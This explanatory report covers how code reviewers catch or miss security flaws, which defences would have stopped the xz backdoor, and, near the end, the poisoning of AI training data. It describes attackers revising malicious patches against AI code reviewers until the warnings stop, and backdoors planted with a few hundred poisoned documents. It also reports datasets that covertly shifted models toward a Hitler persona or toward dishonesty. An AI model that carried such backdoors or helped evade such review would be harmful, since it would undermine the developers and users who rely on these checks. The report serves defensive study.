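Paul and colleagues found the caught and missed flaws through separate searches, so 516 caught out of 890 (58%) isn't a reliable catch rate, even though it is close to Wu and Lu's 56.6% for Linux. For the caught flaws, they searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, then checked the results by hand. For the missed flaws, they started with 239 security bugs that developers had later fixed and traced each one back to the commits that introduced it. A longer list of words would have turned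 up more caught flaws, and a few more years of bug reports would have turned up more missed ones.

The search method also affects the comparison between types. The word list included "race" and "deadlock", which reviewers often use when discussing concurrency, where parts of a program run at once. It did not include "use-after-free", which Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) added when they reused the list in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*. Part of the contrast between 182 and 3 may therefore reflect the words that reviewers happened to use. Wu and Lu, who looked only at use-after-free flaws, found almost the opposite pattern in Linux, where the catch rate was lowest for flaws involving concurrency.

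But the word list probably doesn't explain everything. Di Biase and colleagues did include "use-after-free" when they searched reviews of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. They found that reviewers had caught 8 and missed 33 flaws in the group of C++ mistakes that includes use-after-free, and had caught 71 and missed 114 overall (the paper's abstract swaps the last two figures). These totals don't give a catch rate either, because the caught and missed flaws again came from separate searches, one of reviews from 2014 and the other of vulnerabilities listed in 2015.

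Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A call to a dangerous function is visible on a single line, but to notice that a program uses memory after freeing it, a reviewer may have to follow that memory through several functions, most of which the patch doesn't change. CVE-2019-12819 fits this explanation, because the added line looked correct unless the reviewer knew what another function would do next.

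Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a flaw when a change touched many directories, and more likely when they had often reviewed the same file before. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a flaw. The researchers suggest tiredness or haste as the reason but have no definite explanation. If they are right, the few Linux kernel maintainers who each handle hundreds of patches in a release may be more likely to miss flaws.

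The odds that reviewers caught a flaw were 4.55 times as high when the author labelled the change as a bug fix. That is mildly encouraging, since a hypocrite commit poses as a bug fix. Perhaps reviewers take more care with code that has already had a bug, or fixes are smaller and easier to follow.

Researchers disagree about whether extra reviewers help. More than two reviewers took part in 39 (55%) of the 71 Chromium reviews that caught a flaw. di Biase and colleagues treat this as initial evidence in favour of more reviewers, but they did not count the reviewers in reviews that missed flaws. If 55% of those reviews also had more than two reviewers, the comparison would show no benefit from the extra people. Reviewers may also sometimes have brought in others because they already suspected a flaw. In three of the 71 cases, a reviewer called in a security expert. Paul and colleagues compared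 caught and missed flaws and found no significant effect from the number of reviewers.

### Flaws that reviewers raise but nobody fixes

A flaw can get into the code even after a reviewer notices it. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. The researchers looked for coding weaknesses, which include any mistake that could lead to a security problem and so are a broader category than vulnerabilities. Software ranked the comments by how closely they resembled descriptions of 40 kinds of weakness, and the researchers read the highest-ranked ones.

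Reviewers had raised 35 of the 40 kinds, but they did not concentrate on those that had caused the most trouble. Mistakes in handling memory and other resources each accounted for 17–29% of the projects' known vulnerabilities, but only 4–9% of reviewers' concerns. Reviewers may overlook such mistakes. Or authors may rarely make them, but the ones they do make may be unusually likely to become vulnerabilities.

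Authors tried to fix the code in response to 39–41% of the concerns. They acknowledged another 30–36% without changing the patch, sometimes because they promised a separate fix and sometimes because they and the reviewer could not agree on one. Discussion cleared up a further 14–26%, often because there was no real problem. In 6–9% of cases, a maintainer merged the patch while the discussion was unresolved.

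An experimenter would count all of these as detections, but a patient insider has another chance to get the flaw accepted in the discussion that follows. Someone with a good reputation can promise to fix the problem later, or argue until the reviewer gives up. Collin gave up in this way twice when reviewing harmless changes to xz. Charoenwet and colleagues did not look for malicious authors, so they cannot say how often this works.

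### Why the share of comments is not a catch rate

Some widely quoted studies found that few code review comments concern security, which seems to suggest that reviewers hardly ever find security flaws. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen comments by Chromium reviewers and found that 11, about 1%, concerned security. Yu and colleagues found 614 security comments among 432,585 (0.14%) from OpenStack and Qt, two other large open-source communities.

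These figures measure what reviewers talk about. Suppose that a project's reviewers write 1,000 comments and ten of them point out a security flaw. If the code had ten flaws, the reviewers caught every one. If it had 100, they caught a tenth. The share of comments is 1% either way. In symbols, the two quantities are

$$P(\text{flaw raised} \mid \text{comment}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{flaw raised} \mid \text{flaw present}).$$

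Only the second is a catch rate, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many flaws were present.

*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes the same objection to a paper by three Microsoft researchers. The paper argued that reviews often fail to find serious bugs, because only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect. The blogger compares this to smoking, which causes more than 80% of lung cancers even though only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer. A reviewer may also write several comments on one patch, and the blogger says that with an average of four, more than half of all reviews would mention a defect. That estimate is slightly too high, since four independent comments would include at least one about a defect 48% of the time, but this is still far more than 15%.

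The measured share of security comments also depends on how researchers look for them. Di Biase and colleagues read a random sample of comments, while Yu and colleagues read only those that contained certain words. That alone could explain much of the sevenfold difference between their results.

### AI reviewers and false alarms

Many projects now use AI models to review patches. These reviewers still miss many deliberate attacks, even though they don't get tired and their owners can include the security instruction in every request. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reported that AI reviewers detected 50–60% of 208 deliberately malicious changes when they reviewed changes one by one, but only 16–22% when they reviewed many together. Models improve quickly, so these rates may soon be out of date.

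A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a program that rejected every patch would stop every attack. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of harmless changes, it would raise about 717 false alarms on the 14,344 changes in Linux 6.19, or about ten a day over the 70-day cycle. If one change was malicious and the AI reviewer flagged it, maintainers would still have to pick it out from more than 700 harmless ones. They would probably start dismissing the warnings long before they reached it.

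*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that includes harmless changes and counts blocking one as a false alarm. The test separately scores whether the reviewer blocks a bad change, identifies the right flaw, and gives sound evidence. By that standard, the kernel maintainer who held up the Minnesota group's flash memory patch would have received credit for blocking it but not for identifying its flaw.

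AI reviewers may also help attackers. One of the AI reviewers in the test, CodeRabbit, is a commercial product that anyone can get through GitHub's marketplace. An attacker who knows which product a project uses could privately run a malicious patch through it and keep revising the patch until the warnings stop, so that human maintainers see only the final version.

### Two reviewers, three attempts

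Projects often ask for a second reviewer so that one can catch what the other misses. This helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same things.

Take Wu and Lu's baseline catch rate of 56.6%, despite its problems, as an example. One reviewer then misses 43.4% of flaws. If a second reviewer has the same catch rate and their misses are independent, both miss a flaw with probability

$$0.434^2 \approx 0.19.$$

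If the two reviewers have exactly the same blind spots, the second adds nothing and 43% of the flaws still get through.

An attacker who makes three independent attempts against one such reviewer succeeds at least once 82% of the time ($1 - 0.566^3$). A second independent reviewer would reduce this to 47%. Most projects struggle to find even one reviewer for every patch, and they would need five independent reviewers per patch to get the attacker's chance of success below 5%.

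Independence is a poor assumption for reviewers, mainly because some flaws are harder to see than others. Let $m$ be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw. Two such reviewers, working separately, both miss it with probability $m^2$. The average over all flaws is

$$E[m^2] = (E[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m).$$

The 19% above is only the first term. It is correct only if every flaw is equally hard to see, which makes the variance zero. If some flaws are harder to see than others, the true figure is higher, even if the reviewers never speak to each other.

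The participants in the study by Braz and colleagues worked separately, so their results show how much a second independent reviewer would help. A randomly chosen participant had a 35% chance of missing the SQL injection in the first review, and two had a 12% chance of both missing it. For the negative number of days, the chances were 79% and 62%. A second reviewer therefore helps much more with the famous flaw than with the obscure one. An attacker would prefer a flaw like the one in the experiment with the website, where 32 of the 33 people without a security instruction missed the private details in the log. Two of those 33 people, chosen at random, would both have missed them 94% of the time.

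Reviewers in a real project are probably even less independent. They often learned the code from the same people and can read each other's comments. If a respected colleague has already approved a patch, the second reviewer may only skim it. Two reviewers might do better if one looked only for security flaws, or if neither could see the other's opinion until both had finished.

The attacker's attempts are not independent either. If all three patches contain the same kind of flaw, the reviewer may catch all of them or miss all of them. In the extreme case, three attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, so the attacker's chance is 43% instead of the 82% it would be if the attempts were independent.

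The attacker has other advantages. Reviewers usually explain why they rejected a patch, which shows the attacker what they noticed and how to do better. The attacker can also switch to a different kind of flaw. And a patient insider loses little from a failed attempt, because colleagues will take it for an honest mistake and may help to correct it. The 82% is therefore only an illustration, and the true figure for a skilled attacker could be higher or lower.

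### Whether reviewers trust a familiar author too much

Most of the flaws in the old reviews were presumably honest mistakes. The experimenters planted theirs, but they copied standard examples and didn't try to disguise them. The participants also knew nothing about the code's author. A patient insider's flaws may get past reviewers more often than these did, because the insider can hide them and can be someone the reviewer likes and trusts.

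Paul and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of an author's reputation. They expected reviewers to look less closely at patches from experienced authors, and so to miss more flaws. They measured experience by the number of commits each author had previously submitted to Chromium OS, and found that this number had no significant effect on whether reviewers caught a flaw.

Paul and colleagues also counted how often a change's author and reviewer had reviewed each other's work. Pairs with a long history caught slightly more security flaws, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people careless. The researchers suggest that such reviewers know each other's weaknesses and where to look for them.

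This is only partly reassuring. The number of commits is a rough measure of trust, because a respected expert and a troublesome contributor can have the same count. Knowing a colleague's weaknesses helps a reviewer find that colleague's usual mistakes, but it is unlikely to help them find a flaw the colleague has planted in code they normally get right.

Reviewers may also sometimes trust more than they should. Some participants in the website experiment approved the MD5 code because they assumed that someone had dealt with security elsewhere. One expected "some separate security assessment", and another thought that a different part of the program would choose the password method. They made these assumptions about a complete stranger's code. Collin had better grounds for trust when he approved Jia Tan's Landlock patch.

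A better experiment would give reviewers the same flawed patch under different names, a stranger's for some and a close colleague's for others. It would be hard to run fairly. If the reviewers did not know about it, the researchers would repeat the Minnesota group's offence and also involve an innocent colleague. If the reviewers had agreed to take part, they might stop trusting their colleagues during the experiment. As a compromise, a whole project could agree that planted patches may arrive at some point in the next year, with one maintainer who knows about each patch and can stop it before release.

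## Which defences would have stopped the xz backdoor

Three changes would each have stopped the xz backdoor as Jia Tan built it: packaging xz from its version history instead of its release archive, hiding the test files while building the library, and keeping the compression library out of the login server. Several of the most popular proposals, including signatures and ordinary reproducible builds, would not have stopped it.

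In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) examined each stage of the attack soon after its discovery and considered which known defences might have interrupted it. They call their answers speculation and expect other routes to stay open even if everyone adopts all their suggestions. So it also matters whether an attacker who expected a defence could have got round it.

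| Defence | The attack as it happened | An attacker who expected the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval of every commit | Probably not stopped | Needs unreadable files, a trusting colleague or a sock puppet |
| Building from version history | Stopped | Must put the script where reviewers can see it |
| Ordinary reproducible builds | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Signatures | Not stopped | Not stopped |
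| Provenance records | Stopped only if distributions refuse handmade archives | Must put the script in the version history |
| Identity checks | Perhaps deterred | Needs a real accomplice or false papers |
| Keeping liblzma out of sshd | Stopped | Needs another target |

### A second approval

A project can set GitHub to refuse any change to its official code until someone other than the author approves it. At xz, that person would have been Collin. He would have seen two more unreadable test files in a project that already had many. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that generate such files instead of the files themselves, and Collin could have read those commands. But an ordinary approval rule doesn't require that, and it doesn't cover the release archive, where Jia Tan put the script that activated the backdoor.

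One step of the attack did need approval from outside xz. Jia Tan had to ask OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, to stop testing xz with ifunc. OSS-Fuzz automatically labels a request "ready to merge" if it comes from a project's listed contact who has contributed to the project before. Jia Tan met both conditions, and OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted the change. A Google security engineer later explained that each project decides which of its parts to test. The approval therefore correctly confirmed that the request came from an xz maintainer.

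### Building from version history

The script was only in the release archive, so a distribution that built xz from its version history would have got a clean library, as NixOS developers pointed out in *CVE-2024-3094*.

Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the version history. They could not trace the source of another 9, and the rest used separately made archives or the project's own download site.

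Jia Tan could have responded by committing the script. Developers disagree about whether anyone would have noticed it, but it would at least have been where reviewers normally look.

Some projects have no public version history to build from. The maintainer of Postfix, a widely used mail server, has said he would never want to share code before its release. Building from version history also requires trusting the site that hosts it. OpenNET's *Детали возможной атаки на GNU Savannah, позволявшей скомпрометировать репозитории Bash и Coreutils* (2026) ("Details of a possible attack on GNU Savannah that allowed the compromise of the Bash and Coreutils repositories") reports that the security company Hacktron took full control of a server hosting some of the most basic Linux tools. Hacktron replaced the login keys of the maintainer of Bash, the standard command-line program, and found that it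 could have changed Bash's main repository. The site's administrators fixed the problems in May. Git, the usual version-control system, makes it hard to alter old commits unnoticed, because each commit contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, but it does not prevent an intruder from adding a new commit.

Projects could also keep their release archives but have an automated service build them, following instructions stored in the version history. Lins and colleagues suggest this, and would also like hosting sites to mark manually uploaded files as less trustworthy.

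Another defence works even with a malicious archive. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in a sandbox, which limits what that phase can access. Compiling liblzma doesn't require the test files. If the compiling phase couldn't read them, the script couldn't have extracted the data hidden in them. An attacker could instead hide the data in a file that the compiler does need, but reviewers are more likely to read those files.

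### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source always produces bit-for-bit identical output. Outsiders can then build a package and check that the published copy matches. This exposes tampering on the build machine, which is how Russian intelligence got malware into updates from the software company SolarWinds.

Reproducible builds would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Everyone would have built the same backdoored library from the same bad archive, so the copies would have matched. Yet the maintainers interviewed for *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* said that reproducible builds and signatures had been their main work against malware. Several added that the source itself must be easy for people to read.

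Comparing two builds can still help if they start from different source archives. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes rebuilding xz from an independently obtained archive and checking that the results are identical. One archive could be the maintainer's and the other could come straight from the version history. An inserted backdoor would make the two finished libraries differ, but harmless generated scripts should not, so nobody would have to read the scripts' tens of thousands of lines.

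This check would probably have found nothing on NixOS. The malicious script ran there but stopped without inserting the backdoor because it wasn't running in a Debian or RPM package build, so both libraries would have been clean. To catch the attack, someone would have had to compare the libraries in a build environment that Jia Tan was targeting.

### Signatures and provenance records

A developer signs a release with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Let $m$ be the release, $\sigma$ the signature, $pk$ the public key and $T$ the set of keys that the user trusts. The user accepts the release if

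$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad pk \in T.$$

The first condition means that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly these bytes. The second means that the user trusts that key. Both were true of xz 5.6.0, because Jia Tan had packed and signed the archive and Fedora had trusted Jia Tan's key since May 2023. Neither condition concerns what the software does, so an insider's signature doesn't show that the software is safe.

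Designers of signing systems know that a valid signature does not rule out malicious code from an insider. In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 simulated attacks against a signing system for robot software. The system rejected every package that came from an unknown publisher, had been altered or forged, or was signed by someone the operator no longer trusted. The researchers explicitly exclude an insider who uploads malicious code with a valid key, and leave that threat to measures such as code review.

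A partial defence is to require several trusted people to sign each release. At xz, Collin would have had to sign as well as Jia Tan. This would have achieved nothing if he had signed whatever Jia Tan sent him. But if he had made his own archive and compared it with Jia Tan's, as he did for version 5.4.5, his copy would have contained the genuine build-to-host.m4, and he would have had a fair chance of spotting the altered one.

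Signatures are more useful against impostors, but developers often don't use them. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues studied about 50,000 critical GitHub projects in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*. They found that 95.4% of contributors had never signed a commit and 72.1% of projects had no signed commits.

A transparency log, a public list of everything a project has released, also helps when someone publishes a release with a maintainer's stolen key, because the maintainer can see an entry they did not make. Jia Tan was a maintainer and would have logged the bad release as a normal part of the job, so the entry would not have looked suspicious.

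A provenance record is a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced a file. An accurate record for xz 5.6.0 would have shown that Jia Tan made the archive by hand, which was normal. The record would have stopped the attack only if distributions had required archives built from the version history by an automatic service. Even then, Jia Tan could have committed the script to that history, and the record would still have been accurate.

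### Identity checks

Lins and colleagues suggest that contributors prove their identity before becoming maintainers, perhaps through the European Union's online identity system. Debian has long done something similar in person. Before it accepts a new package maintainer's key, existing maintainers meet the person, check an identity document and sign the key.

To pass an identity check, Jia Tan would have needed false papers or a real person willing to be named. That might have put off a lone criminal. A government could probably supply either, so if the attack was state-sponsored, the check might only have delayed it. Attackers can also steal an identity, or bribe or blackmail someone who has already passed the check. A known identity does make prosecution possible afterwards, although Lins and colleagues concede that the law seldom reaches intelligence services.

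Identity checks can also endanger honest people, such as developers of privacy tools that their governments dislike. All the distribution maintainers interviewed after the attack opposed the idea. They doubted that it would work or that their communities would accept it. Officials at the government summit described by Hamer and colleagues were divided. Some said certain organisations already check the identity of every maintainer whose software they use. Others thought identity checks went against the nature of open source, where people judge a contributor by reputation and visible work.

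### Fewer dependencies

The backdoor could affect sshd only because sshd loaded liblzma, a dependency that systemd's developers had already agreed to remove. Removing an unneeded library is the defence that requires the least of reviewers, because it works even if they trust the wrong person.

Dropping the library protects only the program that drops it, though. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz directly or indirectly. Malka notes that distributions also use xz to unpack the source code of other programs. A malicious version could perhaps alter that code while unpacking it.

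A program that needs a library can run it as a separate process with few permissions. Android does this with its video decoders, and web browsers do it with several of their parts. A backdoor in a separate process could not have changed sshd's table of function addresses. Lins and colleagues think the loss of speed is manageable, but each program needs its own design, and they knew of no general tool for separating libraries this way.

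### Lily: looking for behaviour that is new and unusual

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present a program called Lily that tries to catch backdoors by running the software. It fuzzes the software with generated inputs and watches the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, say, or start another program. It works like this:

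1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from tests of earlier versions. For each input, it records which types of system call occur. These combinations count as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code.
3. If one of these inputs causes a combination of system calls that is not on the normal list, Lily runs the same input on the old version.
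4. If the old version doesn't produce that combination either, the behaviour is both unusual and new, and Lily raises an alarm.
5. It then picks out the changed lines of code that led to the suspicious calls.

One test used a real attack from 2011, in which someone replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with a version that gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a smiley, ":)", in their user name. The fuzzer eventually produced such a name, and the server opened a network connection and started a command shell. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines, and Lily highlighted seven of them.

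Kokkonis and colleagues tested 13 backdoors in widely used open-source programs. Three came from real attacks, and researchers had made the other ten for a benchmark. They repeated every test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on 13 backdoored commits and 83% of runs on 50 backdoored releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. Requiring behaviour to be both new and unusual greatly reduced false alarms on commits, where the rate was 14% for unusual behaviour alone and 10% for new behaviour alone.

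The researchers conclude that Lily would probably have prevented the vsFTPd attack, a similar one on the file server ProFTPD, and a 2021 attack in which intruders added a backdoor to the programming language PHP. The ProFTPD case is uncertain because Lily caught that backdoor in 14 of 20 runs on a commit and only 34 of 80 runs on releases.

The Lily paper uses xz as an example of the threat but does not test Lily on it. The paper acknowledges that cryptographic checks like those in xz can keep a backdoor from activating during fuzzing. Lily would probably have missed the xz backdoor, because a fuzzer has no realistic chance of guessing a command signed with the attacker's secret key. The backdoor also stayed inactive if it detected signs that someone was debugging sshd, and the tool Lily uses to trace system calls might have triggered that check.

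Kokkonis and colleagues argue that code a fuzzer can't reach may attract attention, because developers look at reports of which lines their tests have missed. That would have helped little with xz, because the backdoor arrived already compiled and had no source lines to report. Unreached code is also common. In 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached an average of about 32% of the changed lines it could have tested, mostly because the projects' older test programs were limited.

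The researchers consider other ways to evade Lily:

- **Skipping the test.** Maintainers can often tell a project's automatic tests to ignore a commit. The hosting site could run Lily itself, outside the maintainers' control.
- **Splitting up the backdoor.** The PHP attackers added their code, removed it and restored it. Lily detected both additions 80% of the time.
- **Imitating normal behaviour.** A backdoor could use only combinations of system calls that the program already produces. The researchers think this would be difficult but can't rule it out.
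- **Corrupting the list of normal behaviour.** An attacker could first add a harmless trigger, so that Lily saves inputs that will later activate the backdoor. With 100 such inputs, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode removed the bad inputs, but raised false alarms to about 2.5% and 18%.

### Twenty false alarms for one backdoor

A false-alarm rate of 0.2% sounds negligible, but backdoors are very rare. Suppose that one commit in 10,000 contains one. Lily would catch it with probability 0.9, and would raise about $9{,}999 \times 0.002 \approx 20$ false alarms on the rest. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

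$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 20} \approx 4\%.$$

If only one commit in a million contained a backdoor, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for every 0.9 true ones.

Lily could still be useful at these rates. Checking 20 alarms, each pointing to about a dozen lines or fewer, is far less work than reading 10,000 commits closely. But maintainers may dismiss the alarm that matters, especially if a trusted colleague explains it away, as Jia Tan did with the Valgrind errors.

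*A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* cites earlier research in which package registry administrators asked for a false alarm rate below 0.01%, a twentieth of Lily's rate on commits.

### Would a risk score have picked out xz?

Some researchers score the project or the contributor for risk. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rated 66 important Debian packages, with higher scores meaning more risk. The score combines how many important packages depend on a project, how many binary files it contains, how strictly it reviews changes and promotes people, and how safely it sets up automatic tasks.

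They then scored xz, found several high values and took this as evidence that the method works. But they had designed part of the method around the xz attack and chosen the weights partly with it in mind, so xz was almost certain to look risky. A fairer test would check how many other packages showed the same signs.

| Warning sign | xz's score, out of 1 | Share of the 66 packages at high risk |
|---|---|---|
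| No automatic updates of dependencies | 1.0 | 62% |
| Easy promotion to a powerful role | 0.64 | 53% |
| Automatic tasks from untrusted sources | 0.78 | 39% |
| Binary files among the tests | 1.0 | 35% |
| Important packages depend on it | 1.0 | 12% |
| Essential packages depend on it | 1.0 | 6% |
| Weak review | 0.58 | 0% |

The signs most specific to Jia Tan's method were common. About 23 of the 66 packages had binary files among their tests, and about 35 made it easy for contributors to be promoted. None was rated high-risk for weak review, and xz itself scored only moderate. Essential packages depended on about four of the projects. Such dependence makes a project more valuable to an attacker, but it is the same whether or not anyone has attacked the project. The first sign and the automatic tasks on GitHub had nothing to do with the attack, because the backdoor entered liblzma when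 distributions built their packages.

In early 2024, such a score might have usefully put xz on a shortlist of important projects that needed help, but it would not have shown that xz had a dishonest maintainer. Yan and colleagues also found that the rankings hardly changed when they adjusted the weights or used a different language model, but consistent rankings can still be wrong.

A more direct weakness of scoring individual commits is that it can miss malicious commits by trusted contributors. Shree's *Can You Trust the Commit?* describes Anomalicious, a 2021 tool that looks for commits unusual for the project or the author. It found the malicious commit in 8 of 15 infected projects, and trusted contributors had written all 7 that it missed. A later tool, which examines how people work together across a whole project, found 15 of 19 backdoors, while a reconstruction of Anomalicious found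 5. Kokkonis and colleagues note that many of those 19 cases were student projects infected by the same worm, so the result may not apply to patient insiders.

Attackers can also fake a good record. GitHub credits a commit to whichever account has registered the author's email address. Holtgrave and colleagues found 573,043 addresses in old commits that an attacker could claim, and so take credit for someone else's work. Jia Tan had done the work and didn't need to fake a record.

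### What has changed since 2024

The clearest changes removed features that the attack used. systemd no longer makes sshd load liblzma, and Collin has removed ifunc from xz. Wider reforms have been slower. Debian's tools already allowed packagers to build from version history in 2024, but doing so was still optional. xz's own archives still contained generated scripts in 2025.

Of the five distributions in the interview study, only Wolfi, which a security company maintains, scanned every update for malware. Its scanner, Malcontent, holds back any update that triggers new serious warnings until someone has checked them. Its makers added rules that detect the xz backdoor, but only after the attack. When the researchers tested Malcontent, it flagged 4 of the 10 updates in which they had planted malware and 8 of 30 harmless updates.

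Some users now wait before installing new versions. pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, added a setting for this in 2025. A five-week wait would have protected users from xz 5.6.0, which was public for 34 days before Freund's announcement. But Freund found the backdoor because he was running the new version. If everyone waited, the delay would expose fewer problems.

According to Hamer and colleagues, a US order in 2025 required software suppliers to provide machine-readable provenance records, and a later order withdrew the requirement because the government had not thought it through. Officials at the summit valued in-toto, a system that records who performed each step in making a piece of software, but wanted a simpler version.

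Other ideas remain proposals. Kokkonis and colleagues have released Lily but have not yet tested it on live projects. Enyedi proposes a library of software components that human reviewers have certified, for people and AI programs to build from.

### Who would do the extra work

Most of these controls give volunteers more to do. A second approval requires a second person, and *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. Holtgrave and colleagues cite research in which most developers opposed signatures because of their cost and limited usefulness. Distribution maintainers also objected to malware scanners because someone would have to pay for them and read all the alerts.

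The objection is serious, because overwork helped Jia Tan. A rule that gave Collin more to check each week would have made him even more willing to accept a stranger's help. It might also have led people to approve changes they had no time to think about.

Lins and colleagues reply that companies should pay for the software they rely on, or lend developers to overworked maintainers. They argue that a paid maintainer has more time for review, has less need to hand sensitive jobs to people they barely know, and costs more to bribe. Money would probably have helped Collin, but it can't quickly produce a second person who understands the code.

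The other reply is that someone else could do the work. A hosting site could run Lily, and a distribution could build from version history or compare two builds without the maintainer's help. These organisations also have limited staff, but each can set up a check once and use it on thousands of packages. The maintainer would still have to answer questions when a check failed, and at xz in 2024 the person answering would often have been Jia Tan.

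## What a reviewer of training data can see

Most defences against attacks like the one on xz assume that a careful enough reader can work out what a harmful change does. Jia Tan's scripts were obscure, but outsiders analysed them line by line soon after Freund's announcement. But a reviewer of AI training data can read every word of a harmful dataset and still not know what it would do to the model.

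Harmful examples may be so rare that the reviewer never sees one, or they may fill the dataset but look harmless. Most of the evidence on rare examples concerns crude triggers, which are phrases that set off one odd behaviour, and software can detect these fairly easily. Data that shifts a model's general preferences or aims is much harder for both people and software to recognise.

### An example has no effect by itself

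A line of C has a defined meaning, so a reviewer who knows the language can say what the computer will do at that line, even if they overlook some of the consequences. A training example is only a piece of text, often a question with a suitable answer. Training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that text more likely. What else the adjustment changes depends on the model and on all the other examples.

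Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, therefore measure the side effects of whole datasets. Let $M$ be a model before training, $M_D$ the same model after training on dataset $D$, and $E_B$ a score for how clearly a model's answers show some behaviour $B$. The side effect is the difference

$$E_B(M_D) - E_B(M).$$

No term in this formula refers to a single example, and nobody can calculate it without training the model. Even training doesn't always settle whether a dataset has a side effect, since some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues tested had one the first time but not when they trained the model again.

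In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on one person's harmless preferences, such as a favourite soup or composer. Together, these preferences fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify itself as Hitler. According to Qureshi's summary, this data would have passed "even a very thorough safety audit".

What reviewers can see depends on what they are looking for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran filters on a Hitler dataset of this kind. An AI judge that was told what to look for flagged every planted example and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the others. A real reviewer would first have to think of looking for that pattern.

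Honest developers can overlook such effects too. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models. Nobody has suggested that anyone planted the data, but after the model's release Anthropic found that it had made the model less honest, and left it out when training the next version.

The effect can also come from a combination of datasets. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each chosen for a particular purpose, and may never audit the result as a whole. Reviewers could then check every dataset separately without anyone checking them together.

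### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they need more text.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the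 smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250 or 500. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger phrase raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable, and by the end of training the rise was more than 200.

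The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the largest model's training text, they would have had to supply about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, which uses data closer to what a company's own staff prepare and review. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

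These triggers were all crude, and the largest model in the main experiment was small by current standards. Anthropic writes in its account of the research that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive a realistic post-training run. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

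Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all, rather than writing enough of it. That is reassuring about strangers on the internet, but much less so about a patient insider, whose job may include adding files to the training data.

### What a random sample misses

Nobody can read all the text a large model learns from, so human reviewers have to read samples. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need almost 1,500 years to read them all.

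Suppose that a dataset has $N$ examples, $K$ of them are bad, and a reviewer reads $n$ chosen at random. If the sample is a small part of the dataset, the probability that it contains no bad example is approximately

$$P(\text{none}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^n.$$

If 250 of a million training examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 78% chance of finding none of them ($0.99975^{1000} \approx 0.78$), even if they can recognise a bad example instantly. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 12,000 examples. At a minute each, that would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

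The size of the dataset makes an enormous difference:

| Examples in the dataset | Bad examples | Chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | Practically zero |
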